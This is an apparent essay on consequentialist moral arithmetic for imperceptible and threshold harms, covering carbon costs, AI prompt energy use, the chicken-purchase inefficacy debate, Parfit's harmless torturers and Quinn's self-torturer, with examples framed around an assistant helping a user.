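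US agencies have now largely stopped using the social cost of carbon. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), a memo of 5 May 2025, repeats the administration's charges that the calculation has logical flaws, a poor scientific basis and no foundation in legislation. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that agencies may put a price on climate damage only where a statute plainly requires it. Clark expects such cases to be "few to none" (quoted in Argus Media, *White House ends use of carbon cost*, 2025). In February 2026 Trump also revoked the endangerment finding, a 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which was the basis for much federal climate regulation. Tandon, Keating and colleagues expected several legal challenges to the repeal (*What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’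 mean for climate action?*, 2026).

An agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculation gets the same result as pricing the damage at zero. The uncertainty that critics stress doesn't justify using zero, because the true cost could as easily be above the official estimate as below it. An assistant can inform a user by giving the range of estimates.

### Estimates in lives

Some philosophers think money is a poor measure of harm to people who may die, so they have estimated the harm to life and health directly. In 2011 John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions kill or seriously harm two people. He supposed that climate change would do this to four billion people over a thousand years, and attributed about one two-billionth of the emissions to each American. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome estimated that the lifetime emissions of a person in a rich country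 destroy a little over six months of healthy life. The estimates differ so much because Nolt counts harm over a much longer period and guesses at a very large total.

Bressler estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 will cause one additional death by 2100. About three and a half Americans emit that much in their lifetimes, which works out to 0.29 deaths per American. Cullity's figure of 0.27 is close, but partly by coincidence, because Cullity counts deaths over a thousand years and Bressler counts only deaths from temperature in this century.

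For the user's trip, Bressler's figure gives

Expected deaths: 0.0047 tonnes / 4,434 tonnes per death ≈ 1 in a million.

If each death meant the loss of ten years of life, the expected loss from the drive would be a little over five minutes. Bressler's baseline assumes high emissions for the rest of the century, so this estimate may be too high.

More recent attribution research tends to study large sources of emissions. In 2025 Nerilie Abram and colleagues estimated the effects of Scarborough, an Australian gas project that will lead to about 876 million tonnes of emissions. They expect it to warm the planet by 0.0004°C and to cause 484 additional deaths from heat in Europe by the end of the century. That is one death per 1.8 million tonnes, or far fewer deaths per tonne than Bressler's figure implies. The estimates differ partly because Abram and colleagues count only deaths in Europe,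 while Bressler counts deaths worldwide and expects many in hot, poor countries. But the gap is too large to treat the number of deaths per tonne as settled. Like the 0.005-second delay, the project's warming is much too small for anyone to feel.

### Why an average is not the effect of one more tonne

Nolt and Cullity divide a total harm among the people who emit. The philosopher Avram Hiller proposed the same method for a single drive, dividing its emissions by all the emissions responsible for climate change and multiplying the result by the total harm. Gesang (2020), in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, reports Kagan's complaint that such a calculation is mere "bookkeeping." The calculation gives each driver a share of the total harm, while a consequentialist wants to know what would change if this driver stayed at home.

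The average delay per car can differ from the delay that one car adds, even when every car has the same effect on the traffic. Suppose again that half the commuters are on the road, so each loses 40 minutes to congestion. Dividing the total delay by the number of cars gives 40 minutes per car. But if one car stays at home, its driver saves 40 minutes and the other drivers together save another 40. The total falls by 80 minutes, twice the average, because the total delay grows with the square of the number of cars.

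The same reasoning applies to carbon. One more tonne does twice the average harm if climate harm grows with the square of cumulative emissions, and less than the average if harm levels off at high emissions. It does the average harm when harm is proportional to emissions, which is roughly what Broome expects and what Hiller's method assumes. Bressler's estimate and the models behind the social cost of carbon don't need this assumption because they compare two futures, but they still average over far more emissions than one drive produces.

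Gesang also objects that nobody can estimate the total harm of climate change, because too much depends on events such as the rise of China, which was not foreseen in an earlier attempt. He adds that Hiller leaves out the emissions from making the car. Those would matter to someone deciding whether to buy a car, but the user already owns one, and a single trip adds little to the need for a new one.

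Gesang's example is a drive from Mannheim to Cologne. He grants that it could conceivably push the climate past a tipping point, but the chance is so low that he sees little reason to think the expected harm is immense. The figures for the rush-hour trip are consistent with his view. Its climate damage is less than a dollar on the US range, and its chance of causing a death is one in a million on Bressler's estimate. But most of this trip's cost is the delay to other drivers, which doesn't depend on a forecast of the next century.

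### The energy of the request itself

The assistant uses electricity to plan the trip, so its contribution belongs in the comparison. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app. The figure includes the AI chips, the computers around them, idle reserve machines, and cooling and other overhead. It excludes model training, the external network and the user's device. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, puts the prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, after subtracting credit for the clean energy Google buys.

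OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how the company had calculated the figure. The French developer Mistral reported emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), about 38 times Google's figure for a median prompt. The companies count different things, so the gap is weak evidence of whose model is more efficient.

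Longer tasks use far more energy. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment. The typical values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short answer, 4.7 for an answer with extended reasoning and 150 for a task delegated to a coding agent. The last figure is less reliable because it comes from analysts who multiplied the tokens in their own logs by an assumed energy per token. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) estimates that 63 sessions of agents designing an ammonia plant used between 6 and 116 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 0.1 to 1.8 per session. The range is wide because nobody outside the provider knows how much energy the model uses to reread text it has already processed.

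Agents use so much energy partly because the chips sit idle while the agent runs other software. In one set-up, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server.

These figures are averages too. Google's method divides the energy used by whole fleets of machines, including idle ones, by the number of prompts. One more prompt rarely makes Google switch on another machine, but the average is a reasonable estimate of a prompt's expected effect if capacity grows in step with use.

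The rush-hour drive emits as much carbon dioxide as about 4,100 AI answers by Mistral's figure, or about 156,000 by Google's. Even if suggesting the train takes the assistant a whole extra answer, the suggestion reduces total emissions as long as it prevents more than one drive in 4,100, leaving aside the train's own emissions. Saving electricity is therefore not a reason for the assistant to avoid suggesting the train.

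Small requests still add up, as delays on the road do. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each used 24 watt-hours a day, they would create a constant demand of one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor. A person would use 24 watt-hours by requesting seventy short answers a day, and more than six times as much by delegating one coding task a day.

The table below compares the acts. For a long return flight, it assumes a round figure of one tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger, which leaves out the warming from contrails. For the coding task, it assumes a power grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The range for the short answer comes from Google's and Mistral's figures.

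| Act | Fuel or electricity | Carbon dioxide | Climate damage at $42 to $190 a tonne | Delay to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour trip of 20 km | 2 litres of petrol | 4.7 kg | 20 to 89 cents | 30 minutes on the example road |
| Long return flight, one passenger | about 400 litres of kerosene | 1 tonne | $42 to $190 | no estimate |
| Short answer from an assistant | 0.24 to 0.34 Wh | 0.03 to 1.14 g | at most 0.02 cents | none |
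| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60 g | 0.3 to 1.1 cents | none |

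## Buying one chicken: a small chance of a large effect

An extra car on a busy road delays other people within the hour, but a chicken on a supermarket shelf is already dead, so leaving it there doesn't help it. Buying it can affect only chickens that farmers haven't raised yet, and a shop that sells hundreds a week will hardly react to one sale. The no-difference argument therefore looks strong when a user asks an assistant to add a chicken to the weekly groceries.

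Much of the debate about expected harm concerns buying one chicken. Philosophers in this debate usually grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than a person gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. They disagree about how many more chickens suffer because of one purchase.

### One chance in twenty-five

Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. He orders another crate only after selling all 25, and the farm then raises and kills another 25 birds. A customer who has no idea how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order.

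Expected effect: (1/25 × 25 chickens) + (24/25 × 0 chickens) = 1 chicken.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect, so the customer doesn't need to know it. With crates of 144, the chance falls to 1 in 144 but the order grows to 144, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this argument but quotes two earlier versions of it. In 1980 Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, supposed that one new vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that saves 100,000 birds. He argued that, for a utilitarian, this chance is worth as much as the certainty of saving ten birds. In 2004 Alastair Norcross supposed that each American who eats chicken eats 25 birds a year and that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken. Someone who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance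 of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25, the same number that person would have eaten. Both philosophers said they had made up their threshold figures.

Kagan later corrects one detail of the butcher story. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, whatever the customer's place in the queue. If the shop sells 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if he had sold 66. So none of the 67 customers made a difference, including the one who bought the fiftieth chicken, because someone else's purchase would have been the fiftieth instead. If the shop sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second crate by staying away. Someone who knows nothing about the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

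### What the calculation assumes

Let Q(k) be the number of chickens that farmers raise if customers buy k chickens in total. If the other customers buy k, one more purchase changes production by Q(k + 1) − Q(k). Suppose a customer thinks that the others are equally likely to buy any number from a to b − 1. Adding up the possible changes makes all the terms in the middle cancel, as they did in the sum over drives, which leaves

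Expected effect = [Q(b) − Q(a)] / (b − a) chickens.

The expected effect is an average over the totals that the customer considers possible. It equals one chicken if production rises by an average of one chicken per purchase across that range. So the argument depends on the customer not knowing where the total will fall, and on the thresholds being spread evenly enough that the range contains a proportionate number of them. The expected effect is zero if the range contains no threshold, and more than one chicken if the customer can narrow the total down to a few numbers, one of which is a threshold.

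Kagan accepts that consequentialists have no objection to buying a chicken when the buyer knows the purchase will change nothing, unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. He imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that the butcher orders more chickens only when sales reach a multiple of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. His own purchase would be the sixty-seventh, so it would not trigger an order. He thinks such calls are so rare that the exception hardly matters in practice.

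### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson thinks shoppers are much closer to the position of the person who gets the phone call. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest and burns them in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next time only if he sold more than 18,000 in a month.

Richard would print 5,000 more shirts if sales crossed a threshold. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it to add one shirt in expectation. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far lower, so a customer who knows how the business works should expect to add practically nothing. Yet if 5,000 more people bought shirts every month, Richard would print more.

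Meat supply chains have buffers too. Supermarkets and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat to makers of dog food or animal feed, and this slack can absorb a single purchase before it affects a farmer. Budolfson argues that the buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. He compares the shopper to a voter who knows that one candidate has a safe lead.

He also denies that a rare effect must be correspondingly large. Suppose one purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent. Many ranchers raise as many animals as they can afford to and accept whatever profit results. When conditions worsen, some feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. So the extra cent would barely change the number of cattle.

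Kagan's butcher can keep a buffer as well. In this version, with invented numbers, he sets each day's order by the previous day's sales:

- After selling 46 to 70 chickens, he orders 75.
- After selling 71 to 95, he orders 100.
- After selling 96 to 120, he orders 125.

A pet-food company takes whatever he doesn't sell. The thresholds are still 25 apart, so a customer who knows nothing about the shop should expect to add one chicken. But suppose a customer knows that the others buy 82.5 a day on average, midway between the totals of 70 and 95 at which one more sale would raise the order. Their total has a standard deviation of 4, so it is within 4 of the average on about two days in three. If the totals follow a bell curve, the others have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of buying exactly 70, and the same chance of buying exactly 95.

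Expected effect: (1/1,300 + 1/1,300) × 25 chickens = 0.04 chickens.

The result depends heavily on how predictable the other customers are:

| Standard deviation of the others' daily total | Expected effect of one purchase |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 chickens |
| 4 | 0.04 chickens |
| 6 | 0.38 chickens |
| 9 | 0.85 chickens |
| 12.5 | 0.99 chickens |

The butcher follows the same ordering rule in every row. If his customers decide independently, the standard deviation is about 9, and the purchase has most of its full effect even though the customer knows the ordering rule and the average. Budolfson's conclusion therefore requires both a buffer and sales that vary little compared with the distance between thresholds, as Richard's do. If the other customers bought 95 chickens a day on average with a standard deviation of 4, one more purchase would add about two and a half chickens in expectation.

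Budolfson points out a disturbing implication of judging purchases only by their effects. Factory farmers could deliberately raise far more animals than they needed and throw away the surplus, until no single purchase affected how many they raised. By causing more suffering, they would remove the consequentialist objection to buying their meat.

### How supply chains respond

In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman reply that shoppers can't work out how close the next threshold is just from knowing that buffers exist, and Budolfson's argument needs them to know this. Some buffers have to run down before anyone reorders. For example, an egg producer might refill a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, in which case the warehouse works like a very large crate. Other buffers are constant waste that would cost more to prevent than it's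 worth, and one more sale doesn't change the amount.

Richard's business is also unusual because he never adjusts his print run to his normal sales, as a shop would adjust its stock. *Two inadequate arguments against moral vegetarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a supermarket that sells between 90 and 110 steaks a day and stocks 110. Despite this reliable buffer, it will cut its stock if too many steaks go unsold. McMullen and Halteman add that profit margins in farming and food retail are thin, so companies have a strong incentive to keep waste low. Many checkout systems record each sale and automatically order a replacement.

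McMullen and Halteman reply to the point about ranchers that a small fall in price can affect production even if most producers ignore it, as long as a few respond. Those few are producers who barely make a living or who could easily put their land to another use. Chicken farmers in the United States often work under short contracts with a large company, which can delay the next delivery of chicks or decline to renew. McMullen and Halteman expect these responses to take between six months and a year.

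They also estimate the size of a threshold. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or 900 a day. If the smallest change a company can make is to delay one grower's delivery by a day, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds, and the expected effect is again one chicken. The figure of 900 depends on that assumption, but the expected effect would be the same with a larger threshold, because a purchase would be proportionally less likely to trigger it.

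Another of their points weakens the comparison with voting. Surplus votes don't carry over to the next election, but a chicken left unsold today is still in stock tomorrow and may affect the next order. This also matters for Kagan's 67 customers, who bought 17 more chickens than two full crates hold. If the butcher starts counting from zero each morning, those 17 sales have no effect, but if he carries the count over, they count towards the next crate he orders. Fresh chicken keeps for only a few days, so the point holds best for shops that usually sell their stock before it spoils.

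McMullen and Halteman conclude that each purchase raises production by close to one chicken, which is more than their evidence supports. They have good reasons to think the industry responds, but their evidence for how much is mostly economic theory. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* concludes that attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive.

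### What prices do to the estimate

Even with a perfectly efficient supply chain, production may not fall by one chicken for every chicken a shopper doesn't buy. When demand falls, the price falls slightly, and other people buy some of the chickens the shopper would have bought. Economists use elasticities to estimate how much production falls. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall.

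Suppose a shopper buys one chicken fewer, production falls by x chickens, and other people buy 1 − x more. Both changes come from the same small fall in price, so they are in the same ratio as the elasticities. Therefore

x = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

With an invented demand elasticity of 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Supply elasticity | Fall in production per chicken not bought |
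|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 chickens |
| 2 | 0.80 chickens |
| 20 | 0.98 chickens |

Budolfson's ranchers, who keep the same herd whatever the price, belong in the top row. McMullen and Halteman think the bottom row is closer to the truth in the long run, because companies can cancel contracts within a year and the resources used to raise animals have many other uses. But they admit that long-run supply elasticity is hard to measure and say they know of no accurate estimates for particular industries. If supply responds at all strongly in the long run, the effect of a purchase is somewhat less than one chicken but not close to zero.

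McMullen and Halteman list other effects that could increase the estimate, but they don't put a number on the total. Farmers also keep birds for breeding to supply the hatcheries, and a person who buys tofu makes it slightly more worthwhile for shops to stock it.

The philosopher Ted Warfield objects that such reasoning would condemn almost any purchase. Workers at a phone company eat chicken, so paying a phone bill also sends money to chicken farms. McMullen and Halteman calculate that a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. With the least favourable estimates they could find, the figure is $3.45, still about a twenty-eighth as much as spending the $100 on chicken. So consequentialists can consistently object to buying chicken without objecting to paying a phone bill.

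### When the expected result is bad

The purchase can have a bad expected result even if its expected effect is much less than one chicken. Let e be the expected number of extra chickens, s the suffering of each, and g the buyer's gain from eating chicken instead of something else. The expected result is bad if

e × s > g.

Hedden finds it plausible that one factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs what people gain from eating a hundred chickens. If so, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to give a customer a reason not to buy. The customer at the buffered shop in the example above, where the expected effect is 0.04 of a chicken, would still have that reason. For someone who thinks a chicken's suffering is only slightly worse than missing a good dinner, the expected effect would have to be close to a whole chicken.

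Hedden agrees with Budolfson that nobody can prove in advance that the expected result will be bad, because the expected result depends on what the buyer knows. But he doubts that buyers know enough to make the expected effect negligible. They would need to predict how many chickens everyone else will buy and know where the buffers have put the thresholds. Long-term effects matter too, since a rancher who makes slightly less profit this year may decide to invest in something else. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate those thresholds. Voters are better informed, since they know the rule for winning and can read the polls.

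A more difficult possibility is that sales and thresholds are connected. If suppliers deliberately keep them far apart, a buyer could know this without knowing either number. Hedden replies that chicken production involves many independent producers, none of whom can maintain that gap for the whole market. His reply is less convincing for a single shop, whose manager does choose orders to avoid running out. But the manager will also change the orders if sales drift, so the shop can't keep sales away from its thresholds permanently.

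According to the blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the consequentialist case for abstaining depends on how many people would have to change their habits to get through the buffers. If that is more people than could ever be persuaded, all the willing abstainers together would achieve nothing, and consequentialists have no reason to want them to abstain. If a realistic number of people could get through, each of them may have some chance of being pivotal. The post concludes that strong arguments against individual abstention usually also count against abstention by the group.

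Hedden also describes cases in which the calculation gives a person no reason to act differently. It would be disastrous if nobody grew food, but a person who doesn't farm does nothing wrong, because enough other people farm. In another case, infinitely many people each have a switch. Everyone goes to heaven if only finitely many people flip their switches and to hell if infinitely many do. One switch can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's chance of changing the outcome is zero.

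The calculation can still work even if the outcomes can't be ranked exactly. An extra tonne of carbon might make some people less comfortable and others more so, with no precise way to weigh the changes. Hedden allows that the worlds with and without the extra tonne may then be "on a par," meaning that neither is better than the other, but they aren't exactly equally good.

Suppose n people could each emit a tonne, and one of them thinks the number of others who will emit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The total in tonnes is then equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n if she emits, and from 0 to n − 1 if she doesn't. Totals from 1 to n − 1 have the same chance either way, so she can ignore them. By emitting, she replaces a 1/n chance that nobody emits with a 1/n chance that everybody does, which is clearly worse.

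This proof needs a rule for choosing among outcomes that people can't fully rank. Hedden uses one that permits an act only if some reasonable way of completing the ranking gives it the best expected result. A rival rule permits any act that is certain not to make the outcome worse, and would let her emit. The proof is also less secure if she has a good idea of how many others will emit.

### What better information changes

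Kagan imagines a light above the counter that is yellow when the next sale will trigger an order and green otherwise. Without the light, each of 25 customers expects to add one chicken. With it, 24 learn they will add none and one learns he will add 25. The average is still one chicken per customer. As Hedden points out, better information usually lowers the expected effect of a purchase, but it raises it sharply for the rare buyer at a threshold.

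The light would be fully reliable only if it predicted the day's final total. A customer who sees yellow at noon and walks away achieves nothing if forty more people buy chickens that afternoon and the butcher orders the same number of crates as he would have otherwise. An assistant that reads a shop's stock levels has the same problem, and it can't treat the other sales as fixed if the same model is placing many of the orders.

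Among other resources, fish stocks can resemble the chicken most closely. In the earlier lake example, a fisher who had no idea where the threshold lay caused an expected loss of 200 village meals by taking one extra fish. If a survey shows that the stock could lose 200 extra fish without harm, and only 49 other people are fishing, her expected harm falls to zero. If the survey instead puts the threshold somewhere from 41 to 50 extra fish, her chance of being pivotal rises to 1 in 10 and her expected harm to 1,000 meals.

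Budolfson gives electricity as another example. Turning off the lights in one house changes the voltage so little that power companies can't measure it, and he concludes that the expected effect on production is essentially zero. But unlike meat, electricity can't be kept in stock beyond what batteries and other storage can hold. Generation has to match use from moment to moment, so the operators respond to a total that includes every small reduction. When there is more wind or solar power than the grid can use, however, an extra kilowatt-hour may burn no fuel. Near full capacity, a little more demand can force the operators to start an expensive old plant or cut some customers off. An assistant that schedules a car's charging and can see the state of the grid therefore has a good reason to avoid charging during the evening peak, but almost none to avoid it on a windy night.

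A road near gridlock has a threshold too, but even if a driver learns that the junction won't lock up, their car still adds the delay that any car adds to a crowded road.

An assistant usually knows no more than the user about the effect of buying one chicken. It can't see farm contracts or next year's investment decisions, so it has no basis for telling the user that the purchase is harmless. Uncertainty about the size of the effect doesn't favour a refusal either. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, proposes that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory, and suggests that replies to the no-difference argument may support this view better than the traditional one. An assistant that accepted this view could suggest a vegetarian recipe when a user asks for dinner ideas, but would still order a chicken when asked to.

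Some supermarkets might give an assistant enough data to judge whether a particular purchase is likely to matter. But even if the assistant can see that a chicken will be thrown away at midnight, buying it could still bring the shop closer to ordering another crate if the checkout records the sale and automatically orders a replacement. The assistant would need to know whether the ordering system excludes marked-down stock before it could say that the purchase makes no difference.

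## The harmless torturers and the self-torturer: whether imperceptible harms exist

A farmer can only raise whole chickens, so some purchases must change how many he raises, and a shopper can treat each purchase as a small chance of a large effect. Pain doesn't come in whole units. If many people each add an amount of pain too small for the victim to notice, perhaps no single act triggers a large effect. There would then be no such effect to include in a calculation of expected harm, as seemed to be the case with the haze.

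Much of the debate over whether imperceptible harms exist concerns two thought experiments. In one, a large group tortures other people, and in the other a man tortures himself for money. Both leave out injury and illness, so that nothing matters except how the victim feels.

### Parfit's torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, starts with a case he calls the Bad Old Days, in which a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain.

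The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers. He thinks each acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he offers two explanations.

One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then does a little harm to a great many people:

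1,000 victims × 1/1,000 of a severe pain each = 1 severe pain.

That is as much as he inflicted on his own victim before.

The other explanation works even if unnoticeable changes in pain are impossible. It relies on Parfit's principle about sets of acts that together harm people, which covers the thousand presses.

The two explanations have different implications for another case, the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work. The victims already feel, from natural causes, about as much pain as five hundred presses would produce. He presses his button, knowing that no victim will notice a difference and that nobody else will press. If pain can get unnoticeably worse, he does as much harm as he would on any other day. If the presses are wrong only because of what the group does, he does nothing wrong, because there is no group. Parfit is inclined to condemn him but knows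 many people who wouldn't, so he prefers to rest his case on what groups do together, which he considers less controversial.

### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

The torturers appear in a chapter about errors people make when they work out the effects of their acts. Parfit lists five:

- **Counting a share of the total.** Four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety, and four are already willing. A fifth person who joins them could claim a share of twenty lives. But he could have saved ten other people on his own, and those ten die for nothing.
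- **Looking only at single acts.** Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, yet both act wrongly.
- **Ignoring tiny chances.** A nuclear engineer who ignores every one-in-a-million risk will sooner or later cause a disaster if there are many components and many days on which each could fail.
- **Ignoring tiny effects on many people.** Parfit's example is a commuter whose car delays a thousand others by two seconds each.
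- **Ignoring effects that nobody can perceive.** This is the mistake Parfit thinks people make if they excuse the Harmless Torturers.

He argues against the last mistake with a case about relieving pain. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the wounded. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Suppose that once a hundred people have poured, no wounded man could notice another thousandth. If unnoticeable benefits don't count, the other nine hundred people have no reason to pour, although their water would raise each man's drink from a tenth of a pint to a full pint.

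Parfit traces the problem to two assumptions that both seem true:

- (A) Pain can't get better or worse by an amount that the person could not notice.
- (B) "At least as bad as" is transitive when applied to pains. If one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third.

(A) implies that the men's thirst is at least as bad after 101 pints as after 100, at least as bad after 102 as after 101, and so on. (B) then implies that their thirst is at least as bad after 1,000 pints as after 100. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions is false.

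Parfit rejects (A). In his view, a pain is worse if the person minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop, and people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind. He adds that anyone who keeps (A) must give up (B), and must then admit that acts can together make a pain much worse even though no single act makes it worse. Either way, he concludes, unnoticeable effects can make an act wrong.

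Someone who keeps (A) needs a further argument for that conclusion. Giving up (B) explains how the thousand presses can be terrible together, but it doesn't show what is wrong with any one of them. Parfit's detailed principle about groups implies that each torturer acts wrongly only if the victims suffer most when everyone presses. If one press makes no difference, 999 presses cause just as much suffering as 1,000, so the condition isn't met. Parfit notices this difficulty and says the principle needs a complicated qualification, which he leaves out. Spiekermann reports that Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka raised the same objection, and that Parfit later gave up the matching principle about the water.

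Another of Parfit's rules shows the problem more clearly. Someone who arrives with a pint when the cart is already full has no reason to add it, because the group of helpers would then be too large. Parfit counts a group as too large if one member fewer would not have reduced the benefit. But if a thousandth of a pint never relieves anyone's thirst, every group of more than a hundred helpers is too large, and under this rule most of them have no reason to add their water.

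Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that people shouldn't ignore such acts but thinks Parfit has chosen the wrong cases. Real harms that people fail to notice are usually things like exposure to radiation or pesticides, and pain is a poor guide to how bad they are. She would count any increase in risk as a harm. She cites an estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers. If risk is proportional to dose, a leak that gives a million people a thousandth of a rad each has an expected harm of

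1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.2 cancers,

though nobody feels anything.

She would say the same of the torturers, because each press moves the victim closer to the point where he feels more pain. This explains well what is wrong with a press that others may follow. It doesn't show that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, since being closer to a threshold doesn't endanger the victims if nobody will press again. Her approach works for most pollution but leaves the problem about pain itself unsolved.

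### A dial with a thousand settings

Warren Quinn applied the problem to a single person. In Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but he can tell distant ones apart, and the highest are excruciating. Once a week he may try all the settings before returning to his current one and deciding whether to move up by one. Each step earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down.

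Each week, the next step seems worthwhile to the self-torturer because he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. After a thousand such decisions he has $10 million but, according to White (2017), is in so much pain that he would return all the money to switch the device off.

The self-torturer's preferences violate a standard requirement of rational choice, that preferences be transitive. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, so transitivity requires him to prefer 1,000 to 0. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. If the dial could also go down, someone could exploit these preferences. He would climb to 1,000 for $10 million and pay the $10 million back to return to 0. He would then have endured the pain for no money, and he would be willing to start again.

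Quinn recommends that the man choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. He doesn't conclude that the man should have different preferences. His advice breaks with the usual theory of rational choice, because when the man reaches his stopping point he would still prefer to take one more step, and under that theory he should take it.

Other philosophers think at least one of the steps is a bad bargain. Suppose each setting does him a definite amount of harm and every dollar is worth the same to him. If he would give up $10 million to escape setting 1,000, the thousand steps together do him at least $10 million worth of harm, an average of $10,000 a step. At least one step must therefore harm him at least as much as the payment benefits him, even if he can't feel the harm. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of the book *Paradox Lost*, takes this position and holds that a harm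 people cannot detect by introspection can outweigh a benefit they can detect.

The first $10,000 may change the man's life and the last $10,000 may barely matter to him, so he could sensibly take a few steps and then stop. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), a blog post, removes this complication by replacing the money with short bursts of intense pleasure, but the question of whether any single step is a mistake remains.

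The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) reports a talk by Sergio Tenenbaum on a paper he wrote with Diana Raffman, which connects the puzzle with vagueness and plans. A goal such as living without serious pain is vague. No single step defeats it, but enough steps do, so a person who judges each step in isolation can lose something he cares about without any single choice causing the loss. On this approach, the self-torturer's goal gives him a reason to stop somewhere, though it doesn't specify where. The thousand torturers have no such shared goal. Each makes one choice, and none faces a life of pain himself.

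### Kagan's argument that some step is felt

Kagan accepts that unnoticeable harms might exist where something other than experience matters, but he can't take the idea seriously for pain. If the current rises and the victim's nerves fire slightly faster but the victim feels just the same, Kagan thinks the victim is no worse off. On this view, a consequentialist can't condemn the torturers by simply adding up unnoticeable harms, as Parfit does. Kagan argues instead that the case Parfit describes is impossible.

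In his version, one victim is connected to a machine with a thousand switches, and a different person controls each switch. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. With no switches on, the victim answers "no" when someone asks whether he is in pain. With all thousand on, he answers "yes."
2. Suppose that each state feels exactly like the one before it. Then his answer in each state must be the same as his answer in the state before.
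3. So he still answers "no" with all thousand switches on, which contradicts the first step.

At least one switch must therefore make a difference the victim can perceive. On Kagan's view, he might begin to hesitate, or call the feeling a mild discomfort, rather than jump suddenly from comfort to agony. In a hundred trials, he might complain eleven times instead of ten.

If Kagan is right, the torture machine works like the butcher's crates, and flipping a switch has an expected harm. Kagan draws the same conclusion about the grey sky and about collective harm in general. He thinks all such cases are threshold cases, some with many small steps and others with a few large ones.

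Kagan says this is a conceptual truth, which no experiment could overturn. The claim is bold, because people do seem unable to tell some neighbouring shades or temperatures apart. He answers that failing to notice a difference doesn't prove there is none. A single comparison between two neighbouring states is easy to get wrong. The victim may even never be able to distinguish states 66 and 67 by comparing them with each other, but still find that 66 feels the same as no current and 67 doesn't.

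### Heaps, and the reply from vagueness

Nefsky answered Kagan in the same journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, later in 2011. Her reply turns on the similarity between the torture machine and the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap.
3. So a million grains of sand are not a heap.

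The conclusion is false, but nobody can point to the grain at which step 2 fails. "Heap" is a vague word, and so are "pain" and "feels worse." Applied to the heap, Kagan's reasoning implies that one particular grain makes it a heap. Many people find that hard to believe, and may find it equally hard to believe that one particular switch makes the pain worse.

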